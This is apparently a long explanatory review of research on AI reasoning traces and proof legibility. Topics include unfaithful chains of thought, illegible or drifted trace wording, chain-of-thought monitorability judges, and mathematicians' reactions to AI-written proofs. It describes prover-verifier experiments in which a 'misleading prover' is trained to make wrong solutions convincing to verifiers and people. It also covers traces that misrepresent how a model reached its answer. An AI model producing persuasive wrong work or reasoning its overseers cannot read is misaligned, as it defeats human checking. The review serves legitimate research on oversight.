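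The researchers didn't give the questions to any models. Other models and the model that wrote the trace might do just as badly. This would be easy to check, since the questions are already multiple-choice.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A trace can read smoothly and still misdescribe how a model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) use an analogy to explain how a trace can be plausible without being faithful.

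A language model works out each new token from the text so far and carries nothing else forward. It is in a similar position to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing their memory every ten seconds. In each round, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. They would write whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of their thinking, so a visitor could easily misread the board.

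Levy and colleagues also give an example with numbers. The Catalan numbers, which come up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can calculate each one from those before it. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead and subtract 10 from each number before using it. It would work just as well, but anyone who took its intermediate numbers at face value would misunderstand them.

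These examples show only that a trace could have a hidden meaning. There is better evidence that models often don't need much of what they write. In a 2025 study of open models, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to math questions. An earlier experiment found that strings of dots could sometimes replace written reasoning altogether.

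OpenAI released only a summary of its model's chain of thought for a recent proof, and two human experts had rewritten that summary with the help of another model. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a person would, and that anyone can see this in the released chain of thought. A rewritten summary can show that the argument makes sense, but it's weak evidence about how the model found it.

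### Can people tell when the answer is wrong?

A trace that isn't faithful could still be useful if it helps people spot wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who knew the basic science and math but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answer.

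| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns.)

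Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers, but their results only weakly support this. People who saw the full trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but hardly any more of the wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The trace may have helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but those who saw it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

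How a model sets out its reasoning also affects how well people can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 write solutions in six formats, planted a single error in some of them, and tested 50 people. The participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones. But they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step solutions, and the formats they preferred led to more false alarms. GPT-5 wrote these solutions for people to read, so they may be clearer than its hidden traces.

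### Clear to people or useful to models?

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the traces that people find clear with those that are most useful for training models. They used questions about which events happened at the same time, with four kinds of reasoning:

- DeepSeek-R1's full traces
- summaries of those traces, in under 100 words
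- explanations that another model wrote afterwards
- correct traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts

The researchers trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind. They also asked people to rate five examples of one kind, with 25 people for each. (The paper gives the total number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in another.)

Training on R1's full traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but people rated these traces the least clear. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave R1's traces 3.46 out of 5 and the program's traces, which were among the worst for training, 4.84. They also found R1's traces more mentally demanding to read, rating them 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the program's.

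A rating of 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, so people seem to have found R1's traces tiring rather than incomprehensible. Length could explain much of the result, because a longer trace gives a model more to learn from and a person more to read. Roytburg and colleagues also found that longer traces gave more help to the weaker models they tested. Researchers would need to compare long and short versions of each kind of trace to tell whether people and models prefer different styles.

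### Traces that look like nonsense

The traces in these experiments were mostly ordinary English, but some models have written much stranger text. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in one trace. It also used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in ordinary web text. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces part of a GPT-5 trace that includes the words "Ear illusions" and several stray quotation marks, just before the model turns to the final steps of its code.

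In *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025), Arun Jose tried to measure how common such text is. Jose had GPT-4o score traces, with higher scores for those that were harder to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards for right answers without first imitating written examples, averaged 4.6. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3, QwQ 3.8, and smaller models trained on R1's traces about 3.3.

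According to Sullivan and Koller, performance fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible parts of the models' reasoning, which suggests that the models were using them. But Jose also had a model answer each of 100 questions 100 times and found very little overall relationship between how legible an attempt was and whether it was right.

Much of R1's apparent gibberish came from the way one company ran the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with Jose's code and the same 100 science questions, but used a different hosting company.

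| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 29% |

The difference was larger on the questions that had produced the most garbled traces, where 78% of answers were wrong with the original host and 48% with the new one. The garbled text therefore doesn't seem to have been a better way of reasoning.

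Jose agreed that the hosting problem undermined some of the paper's claims, but thought that the results for Qwen models were probably less affected. Jose also pointed out, in reply to nostalgebraist, that illegible text could help a model more than no text, even if readable reasoning would help it more. Removing the illegible parts tests only whether they are better than no text. It can also delete a calculation that the model needs, regardless of how the text around it is worded.

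### Is strange wording a useful shorthand?

One explanation is that models develop a shorthand. Developers often reward long traces less, so training favors saying the same thing in fewer tokens. Such a shorthand is possible in principle. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models compressed text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still use.

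The shorthand that models write doesn't always save tokens. In a puzzle about events named after animals, DeepSeek-V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens, while each full word takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written out. Writing "disclaim" twice in a row seems even less likely to save tokens.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning traces. When the developers added a penalty for this, the traces became easier to read but performance fell. This may be because mixing languages helped the model, or because any extra training goal would have reduced accuracy.

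### Or does nothing keep the wording in place?

Sullivan and Koller argue that strange wording is mainly drift. If training rewards only the final answer, the wording of the trace can move away from ordinary language without any loss of reward. They define the drift on a given prompt as

drift = Σ P(text) × ln(P(text) / π(text))

and then average it over prompts. Here "text" means a trace together with its answer, P is the probability that a person would write it, and π is the probability that the model would. The sum covers every possible text. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift can grow without limit when training rewards only right answers, but not when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples. This shows what could happen, not how much a typical model will drift.

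They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they suggest that keeping traces readable may therefore harm performance. But their definition of drift includes changes in the answers as well as in the traces. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write down, and a model writes exactly the same traces as people. If the model's error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%, its drift rises from 0.37 to 1.06, although its traces haven't changed.

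Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model copied people's faulty reasoning on a hard problem and then gave the right answer, it would have to be using the words differently from people. But a model could also write correct reasoning in plain English, which would still count as drift because few people would have written it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that making traces readable has any downside.

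Their experiment is better evidence. They trained three small models on grade-school math, either by having them imitate worked solutions or by rewarding right answers. Other small models then read part of each reasoning trace, without the question, and guessed what answer the trained model would give. The Llama and Gemma models could solve almost none of the problems before training, and their traces were harder to follow after training with rewards than after imitation. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and its traces were about equally easy to follow either way.

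This fits Sullivan and Koller's idea that drift happens when a model has to learn something new, but they saw the pattern in only three models. They also trained each model five times with each method. For both Llama and Gemma, the copies that learned from rewards were worse at following each other's traces than the copies that learned by imitation, even though all copies of each model started out identical. If larger models behave the same way, drifted traces will be hard for other models to follow, as well as for people. No people read the traces in this experiment.

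The effect can also be small. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model only to give correct answers, and its legibility score fell by 2.1 points. A model trained with another method in the same experiment scored 94.1. A model assigned these scores, so they aren't direct evidence about human readers either.

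### Leftover habits

A third possibility is that some strange wording is left over from training and does nothing useful. If a phrase happens to appear in several successful attempts, training can reinforce it along with the steps that mattered. A model can also pick up habits from its training text. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 has written a Chinese phrase with one character replaced by another that sounds the same, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the mistake from human writing.

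Models may pick up habits from each other in the same way. Some of o3's odd words, such as "marinade" and "illusions", also appear in traces from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI may have trained the later models partly on o3's traces, but that is a guess. In examples from before o3's safety training, some words had already changed meaning, but the long repetitions were mostly absent. So drift may explain the unusual vocabulary, and a later stage of training may have added the repetition.

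Experimenters could test these explanations by editing the traces and letting the model continue. If the strange words are leftovers, deleting them should not affect the model's answers. If they are ordinary words whose meanings have drifted, deleting them should make the answers worse, but replacing them with plain English should not. If they are a useful shorthand, replacing them with plain English should also not make the answers worse, but the plain version should need more tokens.

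Outside researchers can't easily follow the reasoning of the leading closed models, because the full traces aren't public. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that newer models are always more readable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early 2026, reports that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. But recent open models mostly write recognisable English, though it is often clipped.

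Models also use unusual wording in text they write for their users. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." A programmer could probably work out what this means, but the plain version is "Only owners can merge."

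## Does text written for a weaker model become easier for people too?

Training a model to write for a small model can also make its solutions easier for people to check. The best evidence comes from a 2024 experiment with school arithmetic, in which the human checkers had 45 seconds per solution. Researchers have since applied the idea to harder problems and newer models, but have mostly measured the benefit to other models. An easier approach is to ask a model how easily a person could follow a text, but its answers can look reliable in simple tests and still match people's opinions only moderately well.

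### The prover-verifier game

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. One model, the prover, writes a solution to a problem, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether the solution is right. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its misleading role.

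The goal is completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. Neural networks won't achieve either perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for improvement over several rounds of training.

The experiments used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers. In each round, a new verifier first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. A new prover then trained against that verifier. Its reward depended on how far a solution scored above the average for similar attempts. In the misleading role, a solution 2 points above average gained 2 points if its answer was wrong and lost 2 if its answer was right. The helpful role reversed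 this. In both roles, any solution that wasn't above average lost 1 point, so training always favored convincing solutions.

An alternative reward that put correctness first worked less well, probably because the helpful and misleading solutions quickly developed different styles. A verifier could then tell them apart without checking the arithmetic. With the main reward, a very small model could easily tell the two kinds apart in the first round but could hardly do so in the last, and the verifiers became harder to fool.

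### How well did people do?

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to give right answers. It did very well, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People checked them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably.

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct. They had at most 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use paper, a calculator or the internet. They saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the prover, worked for up to four hours, and never learned whether their judgments were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments.

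The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the original model, although the trained prover solved many more problems. So the training let the prover improve at math and keep the clarity it had learned from human-written solutions, but it didn't make solutions clearer than they had been at the start.

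Kirchner and colleagues also report in their abstract that people became worse at judging the misleading prover's solutions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors may have learned or become tired. Tiredness could explain a fall in accuracy, though learning wouldn't. But in the same pilot, accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds of a different training method, which is slight evidence against tiredness.

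### Do the same solutions convince people and models?

If people had become better at judging only the helpful solutions, the prover might just have learned to write more neatly, which would help almost any reader. People couldn't have improved by accepting everything, since many of the solutions they saw were wrong. The misleading solutions are a stricter test, because many tricks that fool a small model wouldn't fool a person. In the first round, the verifier gave a high score to a wrong solution that was a rambling essay on the meaning of the word "lemonade".

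By the third round, a misleading solution could look like ordinary homework. In one problem, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. A hurried person could easily miss this. If the verifier and people relied on completely different signs, there would be no reason for training against the verifier to move the prover from the lemonade essay to mistakes like this one. Helpful solutions became easier for people to judge and misleading ones harder, which suggests that people and the verifier rely on some of the same signs.

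The signs may be as basic as the number of mistakes. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the misleading solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low. This suggests that later solutions had fewer mistakes, and any reader finds one mistake harder to spot than five. The match between the verifier and people was also far from complete, since another third-round solution that the verifier scored highly stated that November has 11 days.

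The easy problems and time pressure also limit the conclusion. Most adults could solve these problems in a few minutes, so the study mainly measured how well people can check a solution quickly. In 45 seconds, people may rely on whether a solution is well organised and its numbers look plausible, and a small model may do the same. Someone reading a research proof has more time, but may get stuck because they don't know a definition or can't see why a lemma is relevant. An experiment on school arithmetic can't show whether a small model would get stuck in the same place.

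The scoring may also exaggerate how illegible the correctness-trained prover became. The paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, but contractors were told to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a solution with the right answer because its working was nonsense would apparently have been marked wrong.

### Later experiments

Kirchner and colleagues' method lowered accuracy, an effect they call a legibility tax. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the prover trained against a verifier solved about 60% of the problems, while the one trained only on correctness solved about 80%. Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver first learns to get right answers, and a translator then learns to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier without changing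 the answer.

On school math problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached 22.3%, though they note that it couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. The translated solutions were generally shorter and better structured. Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, so it isn't known whether a reader would find them easier to check.

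Another method is to have the stronger model write solutions together with a weaker one. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a random choice determined which model wrote each word or other unit of text. The stronger model learned from solutions that reached the right answer. At first, it almost always repeated its calculations inside double angle brackets, a notation the weaker model didn't use. The brackets disappeared within 20 training updates.

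Writing for a weaker model helps people only where the model and the people have similar needs. When the weaker model worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the stronger model also moved from English towards that language. That is a sensible way to suit the weaker model, but it would make the solutions useless to most English speakers.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended this method to competition math. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct alongside a frozen copy of itself, which became the weaker partner as the trained model improved. When the two took turns writing steps, they kept 99.8% of the score that the trained model achieved alone, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. (The score was the chance that at least one of four attempts was right.)

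The trained model's text also became slightly more predictable to the weaker partner. On average, the change was equivalent to raising the probability the partner gave each token from about 88% to 89%, with no improvement on AIME, which appears to be the hardest of the four problem sets. Jiao and colleagues point out that a successful handover doesn't prove that the partner understood the reasoning. The method may still help people indirectly, because it keeps the trained model's language close to that of the original model, which learned mostly from human text.

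In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, a third group rewarded a model when other models continued its partial traces to the same answer. This raised the model's average legibility score from 93.2 to 94.7 out of 100. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, but adding separate training on the answers more than recovered the loss. The legibility score came from GPT-OSS-20B, which estimated how easily a person could follow each trace. We can't interpret the 1.5-point gain without knowing how well such estimates match what human readers find easy to follow.

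### Asking a model what people can follow

GPT-OSS-20B was using instructions from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Under these instructions, a model judge gives each reasoning trace two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a typical person could follow the trace without help, and coverage is whether it includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. For example, if the problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, a trace containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage.

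Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the legibility of traces that had led to right answers on difficult questions. All five models they tested averaged above 97%, and no trace scored below 2 out of 4.

They checked the judge in two ways. First, they took a clear solution to a chemistry problem and made worse versions by hand, with flowery language, nonsense or missing steps. They revised the judge's instructions until its scores matched their own, so this wasn't an independent test. Second, they damaged a larger set of traces automatically, for instance by encoding the text, translating it into an invented language or replacing words with nonsense. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 50%.

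They report no comparison with human readers' ratings. The checks show that the judge can recognise gibberish, but people also struggle with text that is grammatical and relevant but badly explained. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 99.2% for legibility, yet people in a study by Bhambri and colleagues, who read R1's traces on other questions, found them tiring. A judge that gives almost every text full marks is little help in choosing the clearer of two drafts.

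The researchers also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own traces by repeating the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results were similar, though the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 was larger, at about 6 points instead of 2.5. Both judges come from the same family, so the test couldn't rule out a preference for Gemini's style.

*CLORE* (2026) uses three models from different companies as judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and averages their estimates of how much of a math trace is illegible or irrelevant. Averaging should reduce the effect of one judge's preferences, but it can't remove a mistake that all three make. The estimate also combines illegibility with irrelevance, so a trace could score better just by leaving out a readable digression.

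### Comparing judges with human ratings

Code provides a much better test, because researchers have collected human ratings of its readability for years. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, compared several methods for scoring readability on 1,100 pieces of code from six datasets. They also made real programs harder to read in 13 ways, such as shortening names or adding irrelevant code, and checked whether each method scored the altered version lower.

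| Method | Average correlation with human ratings | Altered Java programs scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Posnett, an older readability model | 0.53 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | 0.51 | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | 0.54 | 96% |
| Wang and Barr's model | 0.63–0.64 | 94% |

GPT-6.1 Sol almost always detected deliberate damage, but it was only about as good as Posnett at ranking ordinary code. A test that damages text on purpose, like the one for Emmons and colleagues' judge, can therefore make a judge look much more reliable than it is. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 means the judge and the average human rating put two random pieces of code in the same order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

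The correlation between GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings and people's ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 across the datasets. The lowest correlation was for a dataset with 121 human ratings per item, so noise in the human ratings probably doesn't explain it. In one example from that dataset, people rated a three-statement snippet 2.6 out of 5 on average. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged the snippet's unexplained numbers and long final line but still gave it 18 out of 20.

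Wang and Barr's own model uses small language models to measure how surprising the names and values in a program are, and combines this with simpler features such as line length. It doesn't ask a language model to judge the program, so small models may be more useful for taking measurements than for making judgments. But Wang and Barr fitted their formula to human ratings, while GPT-6.1 Sol had no such training, and they chose the formula's features using all six datasets. The formula's advantage could be smaller on new data, and nobody has shown that the same features work for mathematical reasoning.

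Stronger models sometimes agree well with experts when judging answers. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers and ten models assessed answers to 44 legal problems. The strongest models agreed substantially with the lawyers, while weaker open models agreed only to a limited extent. But the lawyers and models were judging whether an answer covered each legal issue and reached the right conclusion, which even a very badly written answer can do.

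Even an accurate judge of readability might not know which parts of a trace matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered by having a model continue its reasoning 50 times from that step. In one trace, a sentence about rechecking the problem did not change the chance of reaching the model's final answer. A similar sentence about rechecking the position of a point raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Capable model judges identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. People did badly on a related task with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen traces, so models and people may share this difficulty.

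### When is a small model a useful guide?

Using a small model makes most sense when the text is a short solution, the right answers are known, and people will check it quickly. The small model, called the verifier, also has to be the right size relative to the prover, the model that writes the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. The solutions became repetitive nonsense with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and were accurate but hard to read with one as large as the prover.

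A small model is a poor guide to a text that it can't check. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a model near the limit of its ability may reject sound arguments or miss flaws. If a small model rejects a step in a research proof, the author may have explained the step badly, or the model may not know enough mathematics. Giving the model the background result and asking again would help tell which. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people can also misjudge a check, even when told exactly what to check. A model that predicts human readers well should therefore fail on some of the same passages as they do, so it would not be the best available checker.

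Using several different models as readers is probably safer than using one, because text that suits one model may depend on that model's habits. In the experiment that rewarded a model when others could continue its reasoning, the model admitted more often that a hint had changed its answer. Most of that improvement disappeared when three copies of the model itself replaced the three different listeners.

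An author or developer can test fairly cheaply whether a small model predicts which version of an explanation people will check more accurately. They could take 50 pairs of passages that explain the same step in different ways and have different people look for planted errors in each version. They could then count the pairs in which the version people checked more accurately was also the one the model found easier. A model choosing at random would match people on 32 or more pairs only about 3% of the time. A model that was right 69% of the time would match them on about 34 or 35.

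## Why do mathematicians find AI-written proofs hard to read?

Mathematicians have complained that some AI-written proofs are extremely long, some lack intermediate results that would help a reader, some use unfamiliar approaches, and many explain easy steps in more detail than hard ones. Some proofs would be hard to read whoever wrote them, because the mathematics is hard. Researchers have measured how AI proofs differ from human ones, but they haven't tested which differences slow readers down.

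### The proofs released in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

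The Riemann proof followed on 20 November as Lean code, without an explanatory paper. Alpöge first said the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, said the real length was about 60,000 pages and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

### First impressions

One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist, had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent on the night of the release. "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics," she wrote, and she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

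She complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, even though known impossibility results seemed to rule that out, and that many citations were irrelevant. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component guaranteed, it gave a reasonable answer, but only by combining claims from all over the paper. The proof also depended on a new code (a way of representing information) that she called "alien craziness".

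The guarantees were in the paper but scattered, and a better-organised version could have stated them in one place, but the new code would be unfamiliar however clearly it was described. Moshkovitz also thought people could learn a lot from the proof. These were all first impressions from a single evening.

Other mathematicians were more enthusiastic. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told The New York Times that one of the October proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). But he was judging the importance of the result, and an important proof can still be badly written.

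AI-assisted proofs also vary in how readable they are. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations for fluid flow was readable, one about the related Navier–Stokes equations was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

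### Length

The October papers include a 199-page proof about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of primes. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, is 62 pages long, but it depends on two other new results from the same release. Checking the whole argument therefore requires reading at least three papers.

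Some AI proofs are longer than they need to be. Sernau's much shorter Lean version of the Riemann proof supports Alpöge's guess that most of the original was unnecessary.

Individual theorems in a large AI project may take no more steps to prove than those in a human research project. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's public library and compared them with Mathlib and two human research projects. The median number of steps per theorem was 27 in OpenAI's projects, 18.5 in Mathlib and 29 in the human research projects. Mathlib's proofs are shorter partly because reviewers polish them before accepting them. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the largest AI proofs are long mainly because they contain many results.

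### Euclid without Euclid's proofs

A proof can also be hard to read because it takes an unfamiliar approach. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in approach by having three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved it once.

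For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite: Euclid's definitions, his axioms and all earlier propositions. Without seeing the human proof, it had to write a step-by-step proof and list every item it used. The researchers then compared these lists with the citations in Heath's standard English translation.

They measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose Heath cites four items, a model cites six, and three are the same. The two lists contain seven different items in total, so

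J = 3 / (4 + 6 − 3) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

The score is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two runs of Opus averaged about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for a run of Opus and Heath. The first figure measures one model's consistency with itself, but Li and colleagues report that proofs by different models were also generally more like each other than like Heath's.

Another model sorted the proofs by whether they followed Heath's argument or a different one. Two of the researchers, who had mathematical training, checked all the errors it flagged and a sample of 18 proofs it had classified as different. They agreed with all 18 classifications, although they found four borderline. Opus made 26 mistakes in 1,395 proofs and corrected them all on a second attempt. The sorting model found no errors in the proofs by Fable or Astra.

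| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Average citations per proof | 4.1 | 7.7 | more than 10 | more than 10 |
| Citations to definitions and axioms | 13% | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| Proofs by a different route from Heath's | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

(The figures for citations per proof follow from the totals that the researchers report.)

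The length of a proof and the familiarity of its argument varied separately. Fable stayed closest to Heath's arguments but wrote the longest proofs. Astra departed from his arguments most often, but its proofs were only about a fifth longer than his. Shortening a proof therefore won't necessarily make its argument more familiar.

Li and colleagues call the models' style "building from the ground up". Their clearest example is Proposition 5.18, about ratios. Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions, whereas the AI proof checks the definition of proportion directly. The two proofs have no citations in common. Different routes were also more common for harder propositions. Opus took a different route 10% of the time for propositions with the shortest proofs in Heath and 69% of the time for those with the longest.

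Opus cited more earlier propositions per proof than Heath did, about 4.6 compared with 3.5. The increase was much larger for definitions and axioms, at about 3.1 per proof compared with Heath's 0.5.

Part of that increase may come from the instructions, which required the models to list every item they used, while Heath often leaves obvious definitions and axioms uncited. A person given the same instructions might also cite many more of them. The extra citations also lower the similarity score automatically. If one list has 4.1 items and the other 7.7, the score can't exceed 4.1/7.7, or 0.53, even if the longer list includes everything in the shorter one.

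The models also tended to cite propositions from further back than Heath's text does, which is some evidence of a real difference in style. Telling Astra to prefer established propositions hardly changed its citations. But Heath's text is only one human version. If several modern geometers proved the same propositions without seeing Euclid's proofs, their citations might differ from Heath's as much as the models' did. Comparing the models with these geometers would show whether the style is specific to AI or Euclid's proofs are unusual.

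Li and colleagues measured style and inferred its effect on readers. They suggest that citing distant results and many connected facts gives a reader more to keep track of. This is plausible, but the effect could depend on the reader. Someone who knows Proposition 5.17 well would probably prefer a proof that cites it, while a beginner might find a proof that starts from the definition easier.

Unfamiliar results can come from familiar methods. Number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving the result in OpenAI's 199-page paper without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. But Leech and colleagues note that the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

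### Missing lemmas

Mathematicians usually make a long argument manageable by dividing it into lemmas. A good lemma lets a reader check a fact once and then use it without thinking about its proof. Two groups have measured how well formal AI proofs use lemmas in this way.

Aryal looked for repeated pieces of reasoning within each proof. If a proof needs the same 20-step argument three times, the author can write it out three times or prove it once, name it and refer back to it. Aryal first expanded each proof so that nothing had a name and every repeat appeared in full. Aryal then calculated how short the proof would become if its author's intermediate claims were reused wherever they could shorten it, and how short it could become if every repeat worth naming had a name.

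The result is the share of the available compression that the author achieved:

share = log(S/A) / log(S/G)

S is the size of the expanded proof, A is its size with the author's useful claims, and G is its size with every useful repeat named. If the expanded proof has 160 steps, for example, naming every useful repeat might reduce it to 40, which halves it twice. If the author's claims reduce it only to 80, they halve it once, so the share is 50%. For a whole library, Aryal summed the numerator and denominator separately over all the proofs.

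| | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |

The second column leaves out proofs that use automated tools. These tools write repetitive passages into a proof, and no author can name the parts that repeat. The tools explain part of the gap, but OpenAI's proofs still did worse in the second column.

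The gap is real but small in absolute terms, because most proofs contain little exact repetition. The paper's averages imply that naming every useful repeat would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 5%. Aryal's method can't detect a general lemma that would apply to several similar cases, so it probably misses the kind of compression that matters most to mathematicians. It also measures the version of the proof that Lean's kernel checks, which people rarely read.

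Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs contained many intermediate claims that saved no space. About 40% of the proofs were larger with their claims than without them, compared with 26% in the human research projects and 13% in Mathlib. This doesn't necessarily make the proofs harder to read, because a claim that is used only once adds a step but can still show the reader where the argument is going. In Mathlib, 74% of the intermediate claims are also used only once.

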